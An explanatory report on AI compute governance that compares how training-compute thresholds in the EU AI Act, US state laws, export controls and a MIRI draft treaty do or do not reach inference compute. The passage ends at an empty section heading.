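# Training compute or inference compute: which must an AI regime cover?

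## What are training compute and inference compute, and what does it mean to cover them?

Computing power, or compute, is one of the main ingredients of modern AI. Developers use it to make a model, a process called training. Each run of the finished model, called inference, uses additional compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. Inference compute is the number used to run it, which can be counted per piece of text, per task, or over the model's whole life.

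Most rules and proposed agreements on advanced AI are triggered by training compute. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, training compute corresponds fairly well to what a model can do, developers can estimate it before they start, and outsiders can verify it afterwards. But once a model is trained, people can run it on much smaller and more scattered hardware. Is it then enough for a regime (a set of national or international rules, with the means to enforce them) to control large training runs? If not, how many more of the world's chips must it reach?

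### From weights to agents

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. For practical purposes, the model is a file of these weights, containing billions or even trillions of numbers. Anyone with the file, the right software and suitable chips can run the model. Researchers also use the term "parameters", which covers the weights and a few other learned numbers.

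A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model predicts tokens across an enormous body of text while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Post-training used to take little compute by comparison, and for many models it still does, but *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) notes that xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model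 as on pre-training.

During inference the weights stay fixed. The model first processes the whole input, then produces its output one token at a time. Since about 2024, developers have made large performance gains by letting models write long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, which uses more tokens and so more computation. This approach is called inference scaling.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. The surrounding software that makes this possible is called scaffolding. Turning a chatbot into an agent requires no new weights, although developers now often train models for agent work. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights and run it on their own machines with any scaffolding they like.

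### Six operations and two

Two rules of thumb give the cost of all this, and both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. As a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A model with *N* parameters therefore needs about 2*N* operations per token to run. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how far each weight contributed to the error, and that costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The sum is 6*N* per token. With *D* for the number of training tokens and *T* for the number of tokens the model handles afterwards:

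- training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*
- inference compute ≈ 2 × *N* × *T*

Many recent models send each token through only part of the network. For these models, *N* is the number of active parameters, those used to process a given token. The other parameters add no arithmetic but still take up memory.

Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the amount of text that Meta used for its Llama 3 models, takes 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion, or about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Running the model takes 60 billion operations per token, so inference has used as much compute as training after 45 trillion tokens, three times the number of training tokens. This ratio is the same for a model of any size, because training and inference compute are both proportional to the number of active parameters.

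How long it takes to process 45 trillion tokens, the point at which inference compute equals training compute, depends on who is running the model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI trends, cites Google's figure of 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its platforms. At that rate, 45 trillion tokens take between ten and eleven hours. Meta's 85,000 employees, who used 60 trillion tokens in one month, would need a little over three weeks. One person with an agent that processes ten million tokens a day would need some 12,000 years. So the inference compute behind a popular model can exceed its training compute many times over, while any single use remains a tiny fraction of it. A task of one million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, one part in 45 million of the training run.

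Developers plan for this. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes et al., 2024) adds the formulas for training and inference compute and shows that, for a given quality and demand, the total is lowest for a smaller model trained on more text. A developer who wants the quality of a conventionally trained 30-billion-parameter model, and expects to serve ten trillion tokens, can save 28% of total compute by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. The motive is commercial, but it also matters for governance that the heavier training yields a model that takes less compute for anyone to run.

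Both formulas are approximations that become less accurate as inputs get longer, because they leave out most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that attention increases compute by a fraction equal to the context length in tokens divided by twelve times the network's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). This hardly mattered at the 1,024-token contexts they used. But in a network with a width of 6,000, a 72,000-token context doubles the compute per token, and agents often work with contexts of about that length. For agent work, 2*N* is therefore best read as a lower bound on compute per token.

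People also differ on what counts as training. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out earlier test runs and post-training, whereas the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The choice matters more with reinforcement learning, because the model must generate attempts before it can learn from them, and generating is inference. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass for writing each attempt, another for comparing it with a reference model, and the usual training compute for the update, for a total of 2*N* + 2*N* + 6*N*, or 10*N*, per token of an attempt. Ord separates inference during training from inference at deployment. Here, the former counts as training compute because it goes into producing the weights.

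### Totals, rates and the H100-equivalent

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the arithmetic done. The similar-looking unit FLOP/s measures how many of these operations a piece of hardware can do per second. The difference is like that between the distance a car has travelled and its speed.

Analysts quote hardware speeds in H100-equivalents because the raw numbers are unwieldy. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, which performs up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips at 8 bits instead, but finds that the choice seldom matters because most chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. On that measure, Google's TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) estimates that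 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of about 33 H100s. These figures are based on theoretical maximum speeds, and chips run slower in practice by amounts that depend on the work.

Dividing a training run's total FLOP by the chips' combined FLOP/s gives the time it takes. At half their peak speed, 1,000 H100s would finish the example's 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations in about 63 days, and 16 would take nearly eleven years. A limit on total FLOP applies to a model however slowly someone trains it, while a limit on FLOP/s applies to hardware whatever it is running. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and their verification. Four of the eight include numerical limits. All four cap total training compute, and three also limit speed or the number of chips in one place. None of the listed limits caps the total compute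 used to run a finished model.

### Concentrated training, divisible inference

A large training run is a single job in which every update to the weights builds on the one before. Thousands of chips have to work in step and exchange results constantly, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. Few organisations can afford such a run, and each does it once per model, apart from failed attempts. Methods for spreading a run across distant sites are improving, and Bengio and colleagues judge that they have already made many projects less dependent on large central facilities.

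Inference can be divided among many machines because users' questions are independent of one another. Separate copies of a model can answer them in different countries. Each copy needs the weights and enough memory to hold them. Companies gather inference into data centres because a rack of chips produces tokens far more cheaply when it serves hundreds of users at once than when it serves them one at a time, but someone who cares little about cost can run inference without gathering it this way.

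The same chips can also be used for both training and inference. Once a training run ends, its cluster can run the trained model, and Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that such a cluster could run "millions" of copies at once. If each copy needs a hundred times more inference compute to perform well, the cluster can run only a hundredth as many. Inference scaling thus limits how much a given stock of chips can do with a model, though it doesn't settle what someone with only a few chips could do by running the model for longer.

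### Coverage, and what a regime is for

Coverage is the part of the world's relevant hardware that is subject to a regime's rules. Required coverage is the smallest coverage at which the regime still achieves its stated aim. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory start from the principle that any hardware sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. If a forbidden act takes 1,000 linked H100s, the regime can leave out a laboratory that owns eight, so long as nobody can secretly combine the hardware of many such laboratories, but it must cover that laboratory if eight are enough. Their analysis deals only with specialised AI chips, and they leave to others the question of whether gaming cards could also produce a violation.

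Which compute a regime must cover depends on what the regime forbids. It could aim to stop anyone from making more capable models while letting people use existing ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty with this aim. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above a fixed total of compute but allow existing models to keep running. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would exceed the limit.

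Even so, the draft covers much inference hardware. It requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, or about 48 gaming cards by Baker and colleagues' comparison) to sit in a monitored facility, where the monitors' first task is to distinguish inference on existing models from the training of new ones. Monitoring covers chips that only run models because they might later be used for training. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, hope for chips that can run models but are far too slow to train them, and report that not all current inference chips are limited enough. Covering a chip is therefore a separate decision from restricting inference on it, and a regime can inspect a data centre every week while still letting customers ask its models anything.

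Another aim is to limit what people do with existing models, for instance to prevent their use in cyberattacks or in work on biological weapons. The violation is then the inference itself. Its scale can be small, because someone who wants high-quality work on a handful of tasks doesn't need to serve millions of users, and Ord points out that inference scaling lets more models reach that quality. The coverage required therefore depends on the least hardware that can do the harmful task in a useful time, not on the size of the original training run.

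A regime may also pursue both aims. It might bar new, stronger models and allow existing ones to be used as tools that answer when a person asks, but not as agents that act by themselves. This combination is the hardest to state in terms of compute. The tool and the agent can use the same weights and chips, and each token takes 2*N* operations in both cases. Counting operations therefore cannot distinguish one agent working through a million tokens from a thousand people asking questions of a thousand tokens each.

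## Which of the two do today's laws and export controls cover?

The laws that single out advanced models do so by training compute, and none sets a limit on the compute used to run a model afterwards. US chip export rules restrict hardware by what it can do per second, whatever the buyer wants it for. Both also address inference, though less directly. Under the EU's rules, developers should consider inference once a model is in scope, and since 2025 US officials have looked at chips' memory speed, which affects inference, as well as their arithmetic speed.

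### The EU's threshold

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The law as consolidated on 27 July 2026, shown on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still has that figure and requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes this necessary.

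The example from the previous section, a model with 30 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the threshold. Its developer would have to train it on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. At 15 trillion tokens, the model would still count as general-purpose, because the Commission's guide figure for that wider class is 10²³ operations, but its developer would have only lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy.

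The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what counts towards the total. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They should also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, even if they discard some of the data, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Providers may leave out safety testing, failed experiments that contributed only to researchers' knowledge, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from.

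Some inference therefore counts as training compute. If a developer adds a model's output to a private training set, the operations used to generate that output count towards the new model's total. Operations used to generate output for customers don't count towards the 10²⁵ threshold, however many there are, because the Act's definition covers only work done "prior to deployment".

Providers must make their estimate before the main training run starts, and the guidelines allow an error of 30% either way. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold. A provider can then argue that its model is an exception because it isn't among the most advanced. It can't base this argument on its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none.

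A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than the whole training run in the example. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large. Building an agent around a model uses no training compute, so it doesn't make a company a provider under this test, even if the agent can do much more than the model alone.

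### Designation and enforcement

The Commission can designate a model below the training-compute threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act's recital on this power, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, lists criteria that include the number of users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can access. Several of these depend on how people run the model. A small model that performs like a much larger one when given a long time to reason could in principle come under the Act this way, but only after the Commission noticed it and decided to designate it.

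The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and ask the Commission to update it or look at measures other than compute. A higher threshold would catch fewer ordinary models, but it would also miss more of those that become capable through inference.

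The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

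For inference, the most important power is the Commission's ability to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can do this in the most extreme case. If the model runs only on the provider's servers, withdrawal would end its use by European customers. It would have much less effect on an open-weight model, since people who had already downloaded the weights could keep running them.

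### California, New York and the revoked federal order

The first compute threshold in force anywhere came from the US. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required owners to report any computing cluster with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

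California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count towards the total. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from using their models internally. The law therefore covers how a company runs its own models, but only if their training compute exceeds the threshold. Unlike the EU's Act, it doesn't let regulators designate additional models. Ord points out that regulators could switch to capability-based thresholds under the European law but not under the Californian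 one.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed applied to models that used 10²⁶ operations and cost at least $100 million to train, and to some cheaper models distilled from larger ones. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced these criteria with definitions close to California's, including the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and, for large developers, $500 million in revenue. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Neither state counts the tokens a model processes after release.

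### Are these laws silent on inference?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines three of these regimes: the EU's Act, the revoked US order and Britain's non-statutory code of practice. A table in the paper marks all three as "Silent" on inference, and its caption adds that no regime attaches an obligation to inference. This is accurate as a description of thresholds, including those in California and New York, which the table omits.

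In the EU, some AI providers have obligations concerning inference. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, risk assessment should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, "the computing resources available at inference time". Evaluators must try to draw out what a model can do by methods such as "adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools". They must match the abilities of likely misusers and the conditions in which customers are expected to use the model. A test that let the model spend a few seconds on a task would not be enough if users could let it spend an hour.

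An increase in inference compute can also require providers to reassess a model after release. Signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they may define by "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances". They must update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. One listed example is a material change in capabilities through an "increase in inference compute". A provider that makes such a change deliberately must finish a full risk assessment before offering the changed model on the market. A company that lets its model reason for a hundred times longer may therefore have to assess it again, even if the weights stay the same.

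Ord writes that the code requires developers to account for inference compute, which is true of those who sign it. Signing is voluntary, though, and other providers may show compliance by other means. The code also gives no figure for how much inference compute evaluators should use or how large an increase is material. Most importantly, all these provisions are in the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models that the Act already classes as systemic risks. The chapter doesn't cover the 2.7 × 10²⁴-operation model unless the Commission designates it or finds that it has high-impact capabilities. If a third party runs an open-weight model on its own machines with far more compute than the developer expected, the duty to consider that extra compute remains with the developer, who can no longer control how the model is used.

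### How export rules measure a chip

The US Commerce Department's export rules apply to advanced chips whether they will train models or run them, because the rules depend on what a chip can do. Sellers need a licence to send these chips to China and a number of other countries, but sales within the United States and to close allies mostly don't need one.

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. It is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, using whichever bit length gives the highest result. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from gaining an advantage by quoting the chip's speed at a different bit length.

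The first rules, issued in October 2022, also included a test of how fast chips could exchange data with each other. This was a sensible way to single out chips for large training runs, but Nvidia soon sold a version of the H100 in China with slower connections. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test and relied on TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Data-centre chips were now controlled if they had a TPP of at least 4,800, a TPP of at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

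None of these numbers measures memory. A chip must read the model's active weights from memory to generate each token, and when it serves only a few users, this often takes longer than the arithmetic. A chip with modest TPP and fast memory can therefore be poor for training but very good for inference.

### The H20

Nvidia built such a chip for China. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the 2023 limits. The table compares it with the H100 and the later H200.

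| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is larger and about a fifth faster. The example's training run, which takes 1,000 H100s about 63 days, would take 1,000 H20s about 14 months. The H20 could still be the faster chip for generating text for a small number of users. The export rule had limited China's training capacity much more than its inference capacity.

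In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The controls therefore no longer depended only on how fast a chip does arithmetic. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could not use.

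The restriction lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would get licences, and in August the government issued the first ones under an arrangement that would give it 15% of the revenue. Supporters of the sales argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Critics replied that reasoning models had made inference more valuable and that the H20 was well suited to it. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter ending in October.

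In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25%. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 put this into practice by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, but Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds them, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. Exports still need a licence, and shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half of the volume sold to American customers.

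The January 2026 rule added a limit on memory bandwidth to the one on arithmetic performance, but it counts only the bandwidth of DRAM, the separate memory chips that most AI processors use. Some chips designed for inference keep the weights in memory on the processor itself. The first chip from the American company Groq has about 80,000 gigabytes per second of this on-chip bandwidth, more than twelve times the limit, but none of it counts toward the limit. The chip still needs a licence because its TPP is about 6,000. A chip of the same type with less arithmetic performance could fall below the thresholds, as the H20 once did.

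### Gaming cards, older chips and the cloud

The rules exempt chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. Most gaming cards are well under this. Nvidia's RTX 5090 is above it, at about 6,700, so the company made a version for China, the RTX 5090 D, with a TPP of 4,750 and the same 32 gigabytes of memory. In August 2025 it released another version with 24 gigabytes and a quarter less bandwidth. A buyer in the United States does not need a licence for the full RTX 5090.

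Export controls don't exempt chips because of their age, but some older chips are slow enough to fall outside the main chip control. The A100, released in 2020, has a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992 and is controlled. The V100, released in 2017, is not covered by the main control because its TPP is 2,000 and its performance density is about 2.5. Controls on new exports also don't cover chips a country already has.

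Remote access is the largest gap for inference. A Chinese company that rents American chips in a Malaysian data centre doesn't import anything, and when the January 2026 rule came out, the export regulations did not treat the rental itself as an export. In guidance about training, the Commerce Department had warned cloud providers in May 2025 that they might need a licence if they knew a customer from China or certain other countries would use the chips to train models for weapons or military intelligence. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let the department control remote access more generally.

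| Instrument | What triggers it | Does it reach inference? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or high-impact capabilities, or designation | Serving tokens never counts, but designation can consider autonomy, tools and users |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter (voluntary) | The Act's systemic-risk class | Yes, in risk assessments and updates; no numerical limit |
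| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Only through duties on models already in scope, including their internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Only through duties on models already in scope |
| US order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10²⁶ training operations, or a cluster of 10²⁰ operations per second | No inference threshold |
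| US chip export rules (as of January 2026) | TPP and performance density; memory bandwidth also affects licensing | Yes, by limiting hardware for any use, but not existing chips or most remote access |

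## Why might controlling large training runs be enough?

A large training run is easier to regulate than most of what people later do with the model. It needs thousands of connected chips, few organisations can pay for it, and a government that stops it in time never has to deal with the finished model. If these advantages are strong enough, a regime could leave most of the world's smaller hardware unregulated.

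### Few sites and few developers

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, such as data and algorithms, for four reasons. Large clusters are easy to detect, since 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts. Owners can keep other people from using a chip, whereas anyone can copy a published file. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, the supply chain depends on very few companies. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips with machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia has had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

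*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) applies similar reasoning to the training run itself. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without making it much less capable, but cutting its training compute generally makes it weaker. A cloud company can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. Training cost also rises with compute. Assuming that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶. Thresholds at these levels therefore mostly spare universities and small companies.

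The strongest part of the argument is that controlling training lets a government act before a model is finished, which avoids two problems with regulating its use. Sastry and colleagues expect any regime for advanced AI to include rules on how people use models, but they doubt that such rules could prevent the worst harms by themselves. One copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware, so the authorities can't reliably find every copy, especially after someone has published or stolen the weights. A small amount of use may also cause disproportionate harm. If a model designs a dangerous pathogen for one person, that person can send the design to anyone. Even a model that only its developer's staff can use might cause severe damage.

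### A first filter

Neither paper claims that controlling training is enough. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine. Training compute predicts how many errors a model makes on text, the error rate predicts its abilities, and its abilities predict the risk, but each prediction is imprecise. They would therefore have regulators test the model to decide most of the safeguards it needs.

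They also advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was 14%. That reason has weakened as developers such as xAI have put far more compute into reinforcement learning.

Because inference is hard to govern, it makes sense to act on training first, but for the same reason, a government that acts too late has little to fall back on. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute controls work less well on small deployments, especially when the weights are freely available.

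Several of these researchers have since developed the approach. Heim and Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on computing power, worked with Baker on the 2025 study of how to verify international agreements, which covers large-scale deployment as well as development. Heim also co-wrote a 2025 paper on the EU's threshold. Ansari reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that this paper recommends raising the threshold to 10²⁶ operations and reviewing it regularly. Haydn Belfield, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, has proposed an international AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate and an agreement on secure chips modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

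Plans like Belfield's depend on tools that mostly don't exist yet. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as chips that securely meter their own computation, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. Today's laws rely on figures that developers report themselves. For now, an international regime would have to depend on inspectors, sales records and measurements of power use.

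### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes closest to claiming that controls on training would be enough. They think it could hold off artificial superintelligence if governments adopted it soon. They define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft sets three limits:

- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations.
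- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer must report the run beforehand, open its code and data to inspection, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The run may use only techniques on an approved list.
- It bans post-training above 10²³ operations. This is mainly to prevent large changes to models that already exist.

Runs below 10²² operations would need no approval. An international technical body would administer the limits and could exempt uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The United States and China could each veto its decisions.

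Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Small versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, but performance jumped once training reached about 2 × 10²² operations. Because the next jump could be dangerous, the draft places its ban a little below the compute used for strong models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴.

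This caution weakens one of the original arguments for thresholds. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $700,000, which many universities and start-ups could afford. A ban at that level has a larger safety margin than the EU's threshold, but inspectors would have many more potential developers to watch.

The limit on post-training is stricter still, at about 2% of the compute OpenAI used to train its open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. The EU's fallback figure for modifying a systemic-risk model is 33 times this limit.

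A cap on training compute would not hold back progress for long by itself, because the compute needed for a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" but consider it unavoidable.

Companies would still own their chips and could keep running the versions of ChatGPT and similar services that existed when the agreement began. Large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors and monitoring equipment inside. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from its members, so continued access to chips could be a reason to join.

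### Why sixteen H100s?

The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters follows from its limits on training. An H100 performs up to about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of this peak, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. For 16 chips:

- speed: 16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second
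- time to 10²² operations: 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- time to 10²⁴ operations: 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so a developer can't halve its total by using shorter numbers. An unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could reach the level that requires approval in about a week, but would need two years to reach the banned level. The authors consider a two-year run "somewhat impractical". The margin is much smaller for post-training, because the same cluster could reach 10²³ operations in 73 days.

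A cluster also needs monitoring if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections between them, or work together on a task. The memory limit is meant to prevent illicit training spread over many small groups of chips, but it also covers hardware that is good at inference. If the rule counted only arithmetic speed, someone could own 106 of Nvidia's H20 chips without monitoring. With the memory limit, they can own only 13, because each H20 has 96 gigabytes.

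Even so, the limits leave a lot of room for inference. A cluster with 1,280 gigabytes of memory can hold a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter. A small cluster that is too slow for a banned training run is still fast enough to use a model. For the example model with 30 billion active parameters, the 16 chips can do the arithmetic for a million-token task in about four seconds, although producing the tokens one after another would take much longer.

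### How hard are the clusters to find?

A lower limit would cover more hardware, but Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could enforce it. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding them to become "quite difficult" below 100. They set their limit at 16 chips partly because even lower limits looked increasingly infeasible, though they say it might have to fall to eight.

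The table combines these judgements with the time each cluster would need for training and the date by which the authors hope to have it registered.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Difficulty of locating | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
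| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Challenging | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Outside the limit | Never |

For clusters from 10,000 chips down to 16, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size would need to complete a banned run, so the plan fits the danger it addresses. Most AI chips are in a fairly small number of large facilities, so monitoring would cover most of the world's capacity long before it covered most clusters.

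The smallest clusters are a weak point even on the proposal's own terms. The agreement gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but according to the appendix, this is expected to take up to two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Sales records would help, but not everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

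A regime that controls training can tolerate missing some clusters of this size because training on them is slow. Each missed cluster would matter much more if the danger came from running a model that already existed.

### The condition

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments must act "before dangerous AI systems have been trained". If a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference already exists, a regime has to control inference as well as training. The same is true if a model can do much of the work of AI research, because it could find more efficient algorithms that offset restrictions on hardware. They say controls on inference would be more invasive than those in their draft.

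They also accept that nobody can feasibly prevent the use of weights that developers have already released. The limit on post-training would only make it harder to improve those models substantially.

Monitoring inference in large data centres is more realistic, but it is still harder than watching for new training, because inspectors would need to know what a model was doing, such as whether it was helping a customer with ordinary programming or forbidden AI research. Many AI companies already look for users who seek help with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how comprehensive this monitoring is, or whether it would remain reliable as models improved.

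The draft agreement would give its technical body some powers that could extend to inference. The body could limit the speed or memory bandwidth of chips in monitored facilities, and order owners to switch off chips whose use it could not verify. Its power to test models is narrower. The relevant article covers models produced by training declared under the agreement, so a powerful older model could escape testing if nobody trained it further. The draft's commentary acknowledges this problem, noting that new ways of prompting might make an old model perform much better.

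### Does the condition still hold?

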